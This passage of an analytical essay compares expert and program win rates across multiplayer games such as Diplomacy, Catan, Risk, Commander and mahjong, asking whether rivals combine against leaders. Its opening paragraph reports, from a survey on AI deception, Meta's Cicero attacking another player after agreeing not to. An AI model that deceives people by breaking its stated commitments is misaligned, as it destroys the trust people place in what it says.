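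With full press, opponents could say why they turned on a program. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems deceiving people, describes a game in which Cicero, as Austria, attacked Russia after agreeing not to. The human playing Russia asked why, and then told Cicero that it was "obviously a threat to everyone". Players who combine against a leader talk this way, but this is one remark by a player who had just been betrayed, and a human who broke the same agreement would probably have received the same reply.

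### When the players knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports 24 full-press games in which the researchers told the human players beforehand that a computer was playing and had them guess which power it controlled. The players could identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly, so its success at passing as human in 2022 seems to have depended partly on nobody looking for a program.

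Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, or 83%, but each game had only two to four humans, and copies of Cicero played the other three to five of the seven powers. If all the players had been equally strong, the copies would together have won between 43% and 71% of the games. Cicero's wins average between 17% and 28% per copy, depending on how many copies played.

| Copies of Cicero | Humans | Wins per copy | Strength ratio that would give 83% in total |
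|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 28% | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 21% | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 17% | 2.0 |

The table assumes that every game had the same number of copies, but the number varied, so the true ratio is somewhere between the extremes. The result still suggests that Cicero was strategically better than these humans, and *Democratizing Diplomacy*, discussed below, takes it as evidence that strategy mattered more than communication to Cicero's success.

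However, games with several copies of Cicero are poor evidence about whether players combine against the leader. When one copy took the lead, some of the players who needed to stop it were other copies, and the humans couldn't form a full alliance without them. A better test would put one program among six humans, tell the humans which country it was playing in a random half of the games, and compare its scores between the two halves. Researchers could repeat the test with a weak program to separate opposition to a strong player from dislike of programs.

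### One human among six programs

Gray and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, with one human playing against six copies of the same program. The players were Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Championship. Between them, they played 35 games against each of three programs, five with each country. The programs were SearchBot, SearchBot's imitation network without the search (the "blueprint"), and DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues had trained on human games.

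| Six copies of | Mean score of the human expert |
|---|---|
| DipNet | 39.1% |
| Blueprint | 22.5% |
| SearchBot | 5.7% |

Against SearchBot, the experts averaged 40% over five games as France and scored nothing in the other 30, which is consistent with two solo wins and 33 losses.

This experiment measures whether a skilled person can find a weakness in a fixed strategy and exploit it repeatedly. The experts evidently could with DipNet, but not with SearchBot. The experiment doesn't measure how well SearchBot would do alone among humans, and its result is hard to reconcile with SearchBot's games on webDiplomacy. Those games imply that SearchBot is 2.2 times as strong as an average human, so an average human alone against six copies should score about 7%. Two of the best players in the world scored slightly less than that. With only 35 games, this could be bad luck. It could also be because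 the six copies all choose moves in the same way, so they can coordinate without messages, while the human has no one at the table who shares human habits. On webDiplomacy, SearchBot is the one playing among people whose habits differ from its own.

The experts' poor score is more surprising because SearchBot was bad at stopping leaders. The researchers noticed that when one player was about to win, it would sometimes go on attacking the players whose help it needed. In one of Goff's seven games it did exactly this as France, and he held it largely responsible for the opponent's solo. The researchers suggested several causes:

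- Late in the game players have so many units that the orders SearchBot considers may not include any that would prevent the loss.
- It had fewer examples of late positions to learn from.
- It looks only at the board and the most recent moves, so it can't predict well how a player will respond to being attacked.

A human who gets ahead of six such programs should therefore find it fairly easy to go on and win, but most human players never get ahead. The blog post *Winning at webDiplomacy* describes a similar experience against six of the site's bots. The blogger won only two of a couple of dozen games. In one of those wins, the blogger played Italy and was clearly in front by the end of 1903. Human players in charge of Russia and Turkey would have united against Italy at that point, but the bots never did, and Italy finished with 20 centres.

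In games between programs, a program's score depends heavily on its opponents. One SearchBot scored 51% against six copies of DipNet and 69% against six copies of Albert, an older program with hand-written rules. Those scores are far above any that a program has achieved in the tests against six humans. But a program can do very well against six copies of one opponent and badly against six copies of another, so a high score may mean only that it suits those particular opponents. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues note that two equally well-trained programs can each look weak against six copies of the other because they have learned incompatible conventions, so they preferred to test their programs against a mixed group.

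### Tests with language models

More recent tests have mostly measured whether general-purpose language models can play Diplomacy at all. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) used a minimal single-player setting, in which a model has to take centres without negotiating. Only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish it. Some models that were strong at the time, such as o1-mini, could not even attack another power's units to gain centres. All of these models are now several generations old, so the result shows what language models could do in early 2025, not what they can do now.

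By August 2025, language models were playing complete games with messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play full-press Diplomacy without special training, whereas Cicero needed a large collection of human games and purpose-built components. Larger models did best in a comparison between models, but the top model could still do badly against experienced humans.

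*DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model specifically for no-press games. The researchers tested it alone against six copies of other programs, including Cicero. For the main comparison, they saved time by turning off the search that programs like Cicero use to improve their moves, but they also tested DipLLM against Cicero with search. They report the sum-of-squares score separately from the win rate, along with how often each program had the most centres, survived or lost. The Diplodocus and Cicero papers didn't report their games against humans this way, so we don't know how much of those 26% and 27% scores came from solos.

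## Catan: dice, refused trades and the robber

Catan players can hold a leader back without coordinating, but the game can't end in a draw. If they stop her, one of them wins instead, so they remain rivals throughout. There seems to be no published series of win rates for the best human players. The largest samples are of games played by programs. The strongest programs win about half of their games against three copies of an older one, twice the 25% expected if all four players were equally strong.

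### The race to ten points

Three or four players settle an island of 19 hexagonal tiles, or hexes. Each hex apart from the desert produces one of five resources and has a number on it. Each turn, one player rolls two dice. For every hex whose number matches the total, every player collects one resource card for each settlement they have on its corners and two for each city. Players spend these cards on roads, settlements, cities and development cards, which they buy unseen.

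A settlement is worth one victory point and a city two. The player with the longest road gets two points if the road has at least five segments, and the player who has used the most knight cards gets two for the largest army if they have used at least three. Of the 25 development cards, 14 are knights and five are worth a point each. The first player to have ten points on their own turn wins, according to the rulebook from CATAN (2026).

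Tournament organisers may limit turns to three minutes, but the rules in Catan Studio's *CATAN Championship* (2021) forbid them to end a game before somebody has ten points. Every completed game has exactly one winner, so the baseline chance of winning is 25% at a table of four and 33% at a table of three, with no correction for draws. A tournament win is also equivalent to a win at home, unlike a board top in Diplomacy.

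Leader-bashing is harder to detect in Catan than in Diplomacy, where a high draw rate is at least a hint that players are stopping one another. Every game of Catan has one winner, so the average player at a table of four wins 25% of games whether or not players gang up on the leader.

### What a robber costs the leader

When a player rolls a 7, no hex produces anything, and every player with more than seven cards discards half of them. The roller then moves a piece called the robber to a different hex and takes a random card from a player who has a building there. The new hex produces nothing until the robber moves again, on the next 7 or when a player plays a knight card.

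Suppose the robber is on a hex numbered 8 where the leader has a city. Two dice make 8 on 5 of every 36 rolls and 7 on 6 of every 36, according to the table in Board Game Analysis' *The 143 ways to win at Catan part III*. The city would collect two cards on each 8, so the leader's expected loss is 2 × 5/36, or 0.28 cards per roll. That is 1.1 cards per round at a table of four, because she would have collected on everybody's rolls. If nobody uses a knight, the next 7 comes after six rolls on average, so she loses 6 × 0.28 = 1.7 cards to the block. Including the card stolen when the robber was placed, she loses 2.7 cards, about half the number needed to build another city.

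The leader's actual loss varies a lot. A 7 is more likely than an 8, so in 6 cases out of 11 the robber leaves the 8 hex before an 8 is rolled, and she loses only the stolen card.

One robbery will rarely decide a game, but several might. Guhe and Lascarides (2014), in *Game strategies for The Settlers of Catan*, ran simulations with JSettlers, an open-source version of the game with its own computer players. They gave three of these players a better method of choosing starting positions and left the fourth unchanged. The fourth collected 56.5 cards per game from its hexes, compared with 65.0 for each opponent, and won only 15.2% of 10,000 games. Three robberies like the one above would leave a leader about eight cards short, which is roughly the same gap. The comparison is loose, because the better starting positions also gave a better mix of resources, and the correlation between cards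 from hexes and win rate was only 0.21 across 99 simulations.

Opponents have plenty of chances to use the robber. The documentation for Catan-data's *Game Data*, a public collection of games from the website Colonist, includes a sample record of a game with 69 turns. A game of that length would have 11 or 12 sevens on average, and the leader's three opponents would roll eight or nine of them.

A player who rolls a 7 has to put the robber somewhere, so they give up little by choosing the leader and, unlike in a Diplomacy attack, don't need to trust the other opponents. The main risk is that the victim will retaliate. Boda (2018), in *Avoiding Revenge Using Optimal Opponent Ranking Strategy in the Board Game Catan*, studied such feuds with a computer model based partly on how people play. Staying out of a feud improved a player's chances of winning by 43%. If that is a relative increase on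 the one-in-three chance in a three-player game, this player would win about 48% of games. Pulsipher described the same advantage for players who stay out of a fight.

Players can disagree about who is closest to winning, so a robbery that one player sees as stopping the leader may look to the victim like an unprovoked attack. To avoid revenge, Boda advises accepting the other players' ways of ranking their opponents. A program can rank opponents more precisely. Boda explains that the method developed for JSettlers estimates how many turns each opponent needs to win and uses this to decide whom to slow down, but that the calculation would be hard for a person at the table.

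### Refusing to trade

Players can trade resources with each other on any terms both accept. Refusing to trade with the leader is the other obvious way to hold her back, but it is harder to sustain than robbing her because a good trade helps both sides.

Suppose the leader has a 40% chance of winning and her three opponents have 20% each. Each opponent can make one trade with her that raises each of their chances by four percentage points, at the expense of the other two players. Any trade that improves two players' chances must reduce somebody else's, since the chances add up to 100%.

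| Opponents who trade with the leader | Leader's chance | Each opponent who trades | Each opponent who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | 20% |
| One | 44% | 24% | 16% |
| Two | 48% | 20% | 12% |
| Three | 52% | 16% | – |

An opponent who trades with the leader raises their own chance of winning by four percentage points, whatever the other opponents do. But if all three trade, each has a 16% chance instead of 20%, and the leader wins more than half the time. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because the best choice for each opponent leaves all three worse off. An embargo can still hold if the players punish anyone who breaks it, for instance with the robber, or if the leader is so close to ten points that one trade would win her the game.

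How much an embargo would hurt the leader depends on how much she needs to trade with the other players. She can always exchange four identical cards for one of her choice at the bank, and a settlement on a harbour reduces the four to three or two. In the simulations by Guhe and Lascarides, the programs got between 10% and 24% of their resources by trading, including trades with the bank, which other players can't refuse, though humans may trade more.

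Those few cards can still matter a great deal. Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015), in *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to trade and claimed the highest win rates in Catan up to that time. The program was otherwise the same as JSettlers, and it won 49% of games against three ordinary JSettlers programs, according to Gendre and Kaneko (2020), in *Playing Catan with Cross-dimensional Neural Network*. Better trading alone raised its strength ratio from 1 to 2.9. Opponents who refused all its offers would presumably have removed most of that advantage.

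A skilled negotiator can also make refusal less likely. In a study co-written by Lascarides, human players were more willing to accept a trade that departed from their declared strategy if the offer described what the trade could lead to. The study examined persuasion in general, so it doesn't show how well this works for a player whom everyone wants to stop.

### Leaders who are hard to see or reach

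The other players can also block the leader's roads, take the places where she wanted to build, or break her longest road by building a settlement in the middle of it. They can build that settlement only if their own road reaches the spot and no other settlement is next to it. Building a longer road than hers can be even better. If she leads 8 points to 6 and two of her points come from the longest road, an opponent who builds a longer one takes those two points and leads 8 to 6. An older rulebook, *Settlers of Catan Instructions*, calls this a four-point swing.

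But a player's visible points may understate how close she is to winning. Players keep development cards that are worth a point hidden until they have enough to win, according to the rules on Board Game Arena, a website for online board games. A player who appears to have eight points may only have to wait for her next turn to win. A player with seven visible points and none hidden can also win in one turn by taking the longest road and building a settlement. Opponents who react only once a player has nine points may be too late, as they often are in Diplomacy.

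Elliott Yap, a national champion, described both problems in Player2's *Interview* (2025). In his semifinal he depended heavily on a wood hex numbered 6, but at first no 6s came up. The others built up around him and didn't block him because he was behind. When the 6s came, he caught up, used his knights and won by drawing a victory point card. His opponents may have been right about who was leading when they chose not to block him.

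Strong players disagree about how much a table will combine against a leader. In Colonist's *Interview Series 1*, the player DyLighted guessed that starting positions decide about 25% of the game, but added that this depends on how well the others can work together against a strong one. Everybody can see a strong starting position before the first roll, so it may attract the robber early. Drew Elliott, the 2024 US champion, told Tay in *A Dive into the Catan Competitive Scene with DandyDrew* that American players talk and negotiate a lot, while Europeans tend to find the best starting position they can and let the dice decide. If he is right, a leader should meet more organised resistance at an American table, but also have more chances to talk opponents out of it.

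Nobody seems to have published a count of how often players rob the visible leader or refuse to trade with them. Guhe and Lascarides had records of 38 games between humans, but used them to compare what people and programs build, and left robbing and negotiation to future work. Catan-data has 43,947 four-player games with every robber move, completed trade and winner, so somebody could use it to count how often the leader is robbed. That count should be compared with slightly more than the one-in-three rate expected from choosing among three opponents at random, because the leader usually has more buildings and would be robbed more often even by players who ignored the score.

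The dice also let a researcher test whether the robber changes who wins. The researcher could take games in which one player is clearly ahead with, say, seven visible points, and compare those in which the leader rolls the next 7 with those in which an opponent does. Chance decides who rolls it, once the researcher adjusts for whose turn comes next, and nobody collects resources on a 7. If opponents use the robber effectively, the leader should win noticeably less often after an opponent's 7.

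### What the best human players win

Colonist is a natural place to look for expert win rates. In 2023 a user called marcvander asked the site to rank players by percentage of wins, in a request titled *Leaderboard/ranking of all players based on stats*, which was marked "under consideration". Even a published percentage would be hard to interpret if it mixed ranked games with games against beginners or bots. Nobody can calculate a player's win rate from the Catan-data collection, because its compilers removed the usernames that would link that player's games.

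Championship records are too short to separate skill from luck. At one World Championship, according to CATAN, 87 contestants played four games each and the top 16 advanced. CATAN's *World Championship Tournament Rules* (2025) also requires four preliminary games before the semifinals and final. If all 87 contestants were equally good, four or five would still win at least three of their four preliminary games.

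A much better player wouldn't win the title reliably either. Suppose someone wins half of her games at tables of four, which corresponds to a strength ratio of 3. She has a 31% chance of winning at least three preliminary games and a 69% chance of winning at least two, though two wins may not be enough to advance. If the semifinal and final are single games, she has an 8% to 17% chance of becoming champion, compared with about 1% for an average contestant.

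Yap scored 6, 10 and 9 points in his three preliminary games, winning one, and then won the semifinal and final to take his national title. Three wins in five games would give a strength ratio of 4.5, but an average player wins at least three of five about 10% of the time.

The best individual record is a longer one, from a public dataset of 50 games used in *An analysis of: Settlers of Catan*. The same player took part in every game and won 50% of them. The player's strength ratio was 3 (95% interval about 1.7 to 5.4) if these were four-player games, or 2 if they were three-player games. The analysis doesn't identify the opponents, who may have been friends or beginners. The record is reasonable evidence that a good player can win half of their games at some tables, but not that experts do so against each other.

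Elliott believes that Catan is 80% skill and 20% luck, and Benjamin Teuber, the chief executive of the company behind the game, told Tay that people who play less often overestimate the role of the dice. Neither claim can be converted into a win rate, so *Seeding for Success* (2025) is more useful. It had equally capable programs play games with the board and dice fixed in advance. The first player won 22% of games on average, but for 95% of the set-ups this player's win rate was between 4% and 56%.

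A 56% win rate corresponds to a strength ratio of 3.8, so in a single game, good luck can give an average player a larger advantage than Maggi's in tournament Diplomacy. But luck on this scale wouldn't stop a far stronger player from winning most of the time. A player with a strength ratio of 9 would normally win 75% of four-player games. If luck multiplied her strength by the same amounts, she would win 92% of games at the lucky end of the range and 27% at the unlucky end. Even if half her games were at each extreme, she would win about 60% overall. Most games are less extreme, so she would win more often than that unless the other players combined against her.

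### What programs win

Most Catan programs have played against three copies of JSettlers. Gendre and Kaneko report the results of several, including one that uses tree search, simulating many possible continuations before choosing a move. It won 27% of its games with 1,000 simulations per move and 49% with 10,000, although it played a version without hidden information. A later program that learned only how to trade won 52%. The best program by Guhe and Lascarides won 43% because it chose better starting positions and made better choices about what to build.

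| Player | Three opponents | Games | Win rate | Strength ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guhe and Lascarides's best program | JSettlers | 10,000 | 43% | 2.3 |
| Tree search, 10,000 simulations | JSettlers | – | 49% | 2.9 |
| Best program with learned trading | JSettlers | – | 52% | 3.3 |
| Tree search with doubled simulations | Same program, undoubled | 800 | 31% | 1.3 |
| Humans | Programs with an improved strategy | 52 | 29% | 1.2 |

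These ratios are similar to those of the best players in tournament Diplomacy, but they were achieved against fairly weak opponents. The JSettlers programs do try to slow down whoever is closest to winning, so the results reflect some opposition to the leader. They don't show how a strong player would do against three people who discuss whom to rob and agree not to trade with the leader.

The fourth row comes from *Deep Catan*, in which Driss and Cazenave gave one copy of a program twice as many simulations as each of its three opponents. It won between 28% and 35% of games in four matches of 200 games, which ranged from 100 simulations against 50 to 800 against 400. If the four advantages multiply, a program with 800 simulations would win only about 52% of games against three with 50, despite having sixteen times as many simulations as each of them. All four copies refuse every trade with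 other players, so extra simulations can help only with building, trading with the bank and using the robber.

The human results in the last row come from *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents* (Keizer, Guhe and colleagues, 2017). Each participant played one game against three copies of the same program, negotiating through a chat window. The researchers asked for people who had played at least three times before, so many were probably far from expert. Humans won 7 of 10 games against programs with the original JSettlers playing strategy and 15 of 52 against four types with an improved one, for a total of 22 wins in 62 games (35.5%). The paper gives an overall rate of 37.7% because it averages the five groups' percentages without weighting them by size.

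Keizer and colleagues conclude that one type of program, which had learned to negotiate by reinforcement learning, beats humans on average, because people won only 2 of 11 games against it. But a human exactly as good as the three opposing programs would win two or fewer of 11 games 46% of the time, so the sample is too small to support the conclusion. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they say that the sample can't support strong claims about the programs' relative strength.

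There seems to be no published test of one strong Catan program against three humans, although Meta's researchers tested a Diplomacy program as the only machine among human players. *Agents of Change* (2025) doesn't fill this gap, because it tested agents built on language models against another program, which looks two moves ahead and scores positions by hand-written rules. The existing human games have one person facing three programs, so they can't show whether people would stop robbing one another and refusing one another's trades to hold back a winning program.

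## Win rates in games where the leader is easy or hard to attack

In the available records, experts have a larger advantage in the game where the leader is easier to attack. One of the best players of Commander, a four-player card game in which anyone can attack anyone, has a strength ratio between 3.4 and 5. The best players of riichi mahjong, in which it is hard to attack anyone in particular, have a ratio of about 1.2. We would expect the opposite if combined attacks kept strong players from winning more often, but luck probably accounts for most of the gap. A game with little luck and weak attacks would best separate the effects of luck and combined attacks, but there seems to be no usable record for one.

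Players call a game "multiplayer solitaire" if each player mostly builds up their own position, and "bash the leader" if they can hurt one another directly. Wilson, in *Multiplayer Solitaire vs. Bash the Leader*, notes that people use both terms as insults, but that the terms describe many games fairly well. Wilson thinks nearly all "bash the leader" games require players to restrain whoever seems to be winning. Risk and Commander allow direct attacks, while Mahjong and Terra Mystica, an economic game about settling a fantasy map, mostly don't.

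### Risk

Risk players roll dice to take territories from their neighbours. They win by conquering the map or by reaching another goal, such as holding 70% of it. Friends of Risk, a website for online players, publishes results for two groups of games, relaxed and competitive. In the relaxed games, Arco won 33.7% of 410 games and eirik won 28.2% of 252. The leaderboard doesn't show how many people played in each player's games, but the site also counts its games by table size.

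| Players at the table | Relaxed games | Competitive games |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 110 | 0 |
| 4 | 189 | 144 |
| 5 | 105 | 40 |
| 6 | 105 | 31 |
| Baseline rate | 24.1% | 22.9% |

The baseline is the average of 1/N over all the games. Arco took part in about 80% of the relaxed games, so Arco's own baseline must be close to 24%. It would be between 22% and 26% even if the 100 or so games Arco missed all had three players or all had six.

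Arco won 138 games, and an average player would have won about 99 of the same games, give or take 17. This is a real but modest advantage, equivalent to a strength ratio of 1.6 (95% interval 1.3 to 2.0), or winning 62% of two-player games. The player eirik won 71 games where an average player would have won about 61, give or take 13, so eirik may be no better than average.

KeyMistake has the best long record in the competitive games, with wins in 33.9% of 127 games and a strength ratio of 1.7 (interval 1.2 to 2.5). KeyMistake's games are a better test of leader-bashing than Arco's because players could more often see who was close to winning. In 89% of the competitive games, players had to conquer the whole map or 70% of it, and their progress was visible to everyone. In 43% of the relaxed games, players had secret missions or secret targets, so their rivals couldn't be sure who was close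 to winning.

Draws can't explain why KeyMistake didn't win more. Players with at least five competitive games won 209 of the 215 games, so at most six (3%) had no winner. The tables were also uneven, as players with fewer than five games filled 64 seats and won at most six times (9%).

In *Ro0 13*, Friends of Risk profiles a player it ranks 65th in the world at free-for-all Risk, who has won 16.4% of more than 180 tournament games. The profile doesn't give the number of players in each game, so this win rate can't be included in the comparison.

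### Commander

Commander is a form of the card game Magic: The Gathering in which four players each build a deck around one chosen card. A player can attack any opponent, or hold back a card that cancels an opponent's winning move. Tournament players call a table of four a pod. According to cedhstats, which compiles results from the tournament platform Topdeck.gg, a player gets five points for winning a pod, one for a draw and none for a loss.

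One player's cedhstats profile compares their results with the site average, and those comparisons imply that about 31% of pods end in a draw. They also imply that players win about 23% of pods from the first seat and 19%, 16% and 13% from the other three, so an average player wins only about 17% of pods.

cedhstats' *Player Rankings* covers 34,589 players. Among the top 30, Jason Doan has the highest win rate, with 201 wins, 102 losses and 113 draws in what appears to be a single year. That is a win rate of 48.3%, almost three times the average. But Doan entered more than 90 tournaments to get it, and some of them were small. cedhstats' *LEVEL SEVEN'S WEEKLY CEDH EVENT* (2026), for instance, shows Doan winning four pods out of five at an event with 27 players.

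Results from small events can make a player look much stronger. According to cedhstats' *Alex James Stockwell*, Stockwell is ranked 103rd and has won 40% of pods at events with 16 to 31 players, but only 24% at events with 100 or more. If we ignore draws, Stockwell's strength ratio is 3.3 at the small events and 1.8 at the large ones. Stronger opponents at the large events must account for most of the difference, since Stockwell is the same player at both.

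The top-ranked player, Evan Pierce, has a more convincing record, with 195 wins, 124 losses and 102 draws since March 2023, a win rate of 46.3% (cedhstats, *Evan Pierce*). Weak local fields don't explain this rate, because it is also 46.3% at events with at least 100 players (113 wins, 68 losses and 63 draws).

The strength ratio depends on how we count draws. If each of the four players gets a quarter of a win for a draw, as the Diplomacy records do with a shared first place, Pierce has 52.8% of the wins available at large events, and the ratio is 3.4. If we leave draws out, Pierce won 62.4% of the remaining pods, and the ratio is 5.0. Doan's ratios are 3.7 and 5.9.

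Deck choice accounts for little of Pierce's win rate. Players using the deck that Pierce enters most often win 28.4% of the decided pods in the opening rounds, according to the deck's page on cedhstats, compared with Pierce's 64%. The order of play matters more, since a player in the first seat wins almost twice as often as one in the fourth, but over hundreds of pods a player gets each seat about equally often.

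Even the best players lose many pods. In the 514-player event covered by EDHTop16's *Steel City Spectacular* (2025), the champion won six pods and lost four, while the runner-up won five, lost one and drew four.

### Do Commander players combine against the best?

In a four-player game, an opponent has to use a card to stop the leader. That card protects the other two opponents as much as the person who played it, so each opponent would rather someone else used theirs. A leader can win because all three wait too long. But unlike in Diplomacy, the opponents don't need to share a border with the leader or agree on a plan.

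Pierce's profile allows a rough test of whether reputation attracts attacks. It lists the 20 opponents Pierce has met most often, each in at least six pods. If people who know Pierce tried harder to stop such a strong player, Pierce should do worse against them. Across the 20 records combined, Pierce won 44% of pods, compared with 46% overall, and drew 23%, compared with 24%. Pierce won 81 of these pods, while the familiar opponent won 23. The totals count some pods more than once because they included two or more of these opponents, and local regulars may be weaker than strangers at a big event. Still, the records show no sign that familiarity greatly reduces Pierce's win rate.

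The draws are harder to interpret. If opponents routinely forced draws against strong players, Pierce should draw more often than average. Pierce draws 26% of pods at large events, slightly less than the site average of 31%, but also wins so many pods that fewer are left to draw. Of the pods Pierce didn't win at large events, 48% were draws, compared with about 37% for an average player.

That is 14 more draws than expected in 244 pods. Perhaps the opponents stopped Pierce from winning those pods and then ran out of time, or Pierce, facing defeat, stopped somebody else. If the opponents prevented a Pierce win in all 14, Pierce would otherwise have won 52% of pods instead of 46%. The 52% figure doesn't account for pods in which the opponents stopped Pierce and one of them won.

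Pierce wins less often against stronger opponents. In the elimination rounds at the end of tournaments, where most of the players have good records, Pierce won 53% of decided pods, compared with 64% in earlier rounds. The strength ratio fell from 5.3 to 3.4. Some of that fall could be chance, because the elimination rounds had only 77 decided pods. Better opponents would also lower the ratio whether or not they worked together.

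### What a drawn pod is worth

A point for a draw changes how people play, but it shouldn't lead all four players in a pod to agree to a draw. A win is worth five points, so a player with a chance p of winning if the game is played out can expect 5p points from playing on. That is less than the one point for a draw only if p is below 20%. The four players' chances add up to 100%, so at least one of them always has 25% or more and should refuse. The chance of running out of time makes no difference, because everyone then gets the same point they would have got by agreeing.

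cEDH UK's *Magic Tournament Rules Addendum* requires all the players in a pod to agree to an intentional draw. So if all four wanted as many points as possible and judged their chances alike, they would never draw on purpose. They do so because of the standings. A player who needs one more point to reach the elimination rounds may take a certain draw over a 40% chance of a win.

Larger tournaments may create more of these situations. EDHTop16's *Luck of the Draw CEDH Tournament* (2026) records a 21% draw rate at a 52-player event in March 2026, and its *Land, Go* (2026) records 25% at a 105-player event. The rate was 29% at the 514-player event. Pierce's own draw rate rises from 14% at the smallest events to 26% at the largest. Bigger events may also attract players who are better at stopping one another, so the standings may not be the only cause.

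The point for a draw also gives a player who can't win a reason to stop the leader. Suppose Ben holds the only card that can stop Anna. If he plays it, he still can't win, but there is a 30% chance that time will run out and the game will be drawn. Playing the card therefore earns him 0.3 points on average, while letting Anna win earns him nothing. If draws earned no points, Ben would gain nothing either way and would become a kingmaker. Calhamer had the same worry about making draws less valuable in Diplomacy. A drawn pod gives each player a fifth of the points for a win, close to the quarter that each survivor gets from a four-way draw under draw-size scoring.

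Some organisers would accept that risk to have fewer draws. In *Rethinking Tournament cEDH*, Baumann complains of draws, collusion and kingmaking, and thinks that trying to win every game should be the way to do well in a tournament. For small events, Baumann recommends one point for a win and none for a draw. Commander's Herald's *Forging Ahead in cEDH* reports that Mikey Holohan, the founder of TopDeck, said a trial of draws worth no points was likely.

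Such a trial would help show why trailing players stop leaders. If they now do it mainly to earn the point, removing it should reduce draws and raise the best players' win rates. If they do it mainly to preserve their own chances of winning, the best players' share of decided pods should hardly change. cEDH UK already discourages one kind of kingmaking in its tournaments by telling judges to penalise "spite play" immediately.

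### Riichi mahjong

In riichi (Japanese) mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles, racing to complete a hand. A game on Tenhou, the most popular website for it, usually has 8 to 12 rounds, and the final places depend on the total score. Nobody can take tiles from a chosen opponent. The main defence against a leader is to avoid discarding a tile that would complete their hand. Opponents can also wait to win on the leader's discard, which takes points from the leader, but this works only if the leader discards the right tile.

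A mahjong player who is far ahead near the end of a game may deliberately let the player in third or fourth place win a round, because the game then finishes with the leader still in front (Li, Koyamada and colleagues, *Suphx*, 2020). In Diplomacy or Risk, helping a weak rival to grow could be dangerous.

Their program, Suphx, learned from strong humans' games and then improved by playing against itself. It played 5,760 games in Tenhou's expert room, which is open to players of fourth dan or higher. Suphx reached tenth dan, and Li and colleagues place it above 99.99% of the site's ranked players. They compare it with two earlier programs and with the combined record of humans who had also reached tenth dan.

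| Player | Games | First place | Fourth place | Strength ratio w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx | 5,760 | 29.3% | 18.7% | 1.24 |
| Tenth-dan humans, combined | 8,031 | 28.0% | 20.5% | 1.17 |
| Bakuuchi | 30,516 | 28.0% | 22.4% | 1.17 |
| NAGA | 9,649 | 25.6% | 21.1% | 1.03 |

Suphx played so many games that the 95% interval for its rate of first places is narrow, about 28% to 30%. One of the best mahjong players in the world therefore finishes first only slightly more often than an average player at the same table.

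First-place rates understate skill at mahjong because Tenhou's ranking punishes fourth place heavily. In the last round, Suphx turns down a winning hand that would leave it in fourth place and plays for a better one. Bakuuchi finishes first as often as the best humans but comes last more often, and its long-term rank is lower. If we measure Suphx by how well it avoids fourth place, its ratio rises to about 1.45, still lower than Arco's at Risk.

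*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that other programs have since reached the tenth dan, including a newer NAGA and Tencent's LuckyJ, which has also beaten human professionals. The survey does not include how often they finish first. They may do so more often than Suphx did, but the best humans' rate of 28% suggests that a much higher rate is unlikely.

Luck is the obvious reason, since a player with a poor starting hand often can't win the round however well they play. When Li and colleagues compared versions of their program, they generated a million games so that the luck of the starting hands wouldn't hide the differences between the versions.

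We can use the finishing places to estimate how much luck there is in mahjong. Suphx's average place is 2.33, and its opponents' average is 2.56. In a single game it finishes ahead of any given opponent about 56% of the time. If the same four played a series and added up their places, Suphx would be ahead of a given opponent about 77% of the time after 33 games and about 90% after 100, assuming the games were independent and nobody's play changed. The 77% matches Gwen Maggi's record at Diplomacy, converted to two-player games, so one board of tournament Diplomacy separates a top player from the others about as well as 33 games of mahjong.

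### Terra Mystica

Terra Mystica would be a better test than mahjong because it has no dice or hidden tiles, and players can do little direct harm to each other. If combined attacks are the main thing that keeps experts from winning more often at Risk or Commander, Terra Mystica experts should win far more often than they do. A website for the game has rated its players for years, but nobody seems to have published how often the best of them finish first.

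The site's ratings don't show how often its strongest players win. Juho Snellman's *Ratings* explains that the site treats each game as a set of two-player matches between every pair of players. Someone who came second in every four-player game would beat two of three opponents each time, winning 67% of those matches without ever winning a game. Snellman also adjusts the ratings for the strength of each player's faction, and warns that a 200-point gap probably no longer means the 75% chance of winning that it does in the original Elo system.

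Snellman calls Terra Mystica "a much more volatile game than Chess", even though it has no dice. Part of the reason may be that the factions differ. Another may be that players can take a space or an action that someone else was counting on, even if they didn't mean to attack anyone.

### The records side by side

The table below includes the Diplomacy records from conventions. For these, the figure is the share of boards on which a player had the best result. The table omits Terra Mystica because win rates were not available, and Catan because its only long records are of programs playing against an older program.

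| Game and player | Table size | Games | Win rate | Strength ratio w | Draw rate | Source of luck | How rivals can attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahjong: Suphx | 4 | 5,760 | 29.3% | 1.2 | None | Tiles | Mostly by withholding discards |
| Mahjong: best humans | 4 | 8,031 | 28.0% | 1.2 | None | Tiles | Mostly by withholding discards |
| Risk: Arco | 3–6 | 410 | 33.7% | 1.6 | Unknown | Dice | Directly, if they can reach the leader |
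| Risk: KeyMistake | 4–6 | 127 | 33.9% | 1.7 | 3% at most | Dice | Directly, if they can reach the leader |
| Commander: Pierce, large events | 4 | 244 | 46.3% | 3.4–5.0 | 26% | Cards and seats | Directly |
| Commander: Doan, all events | 4 | 416 | 48.3% | 3.7–5.9 | 27% | Cards and seats | Directly |
| Diplomacy: Maggi | 7 | 334 | 35.5% | 3.3 | Shared first places divided | Choice of country | Directly, if they can reach the leader |
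| Diplomacy: Malki | 7 | 101 | 42.1% | 4.4 | Shared first places divided | Choice of country | Directly, if they can reach the leader |

Strength ratios are highest in two games that allow direct attacks and lowest in the game that mostly doesn't. Luck explains this order better than combined attacks do. If combined attacks were the main thing holding experts back and luck played no part, the order should be reversed. Experts do well in Diplomacy, which has almost no luck, even though their six opponents can all talk to each other, but they barely stand out over a single game of Mahjong, which has a great deal of luck.

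The hypothesis, however, allows for luck, which is hard to do fairly. If one game of mahjong counts as a contest, mahjong experts dominate much less than Diplomacy experts. If 33 games count as one contest, the two groups are about equal, and with 100 games the mahjong experts are well ahead, at a ratio of about 9. The records don't establish which number of games makes the comparison fair. Contests could be matched by playing time, but a longer game isn't necessarily less random.

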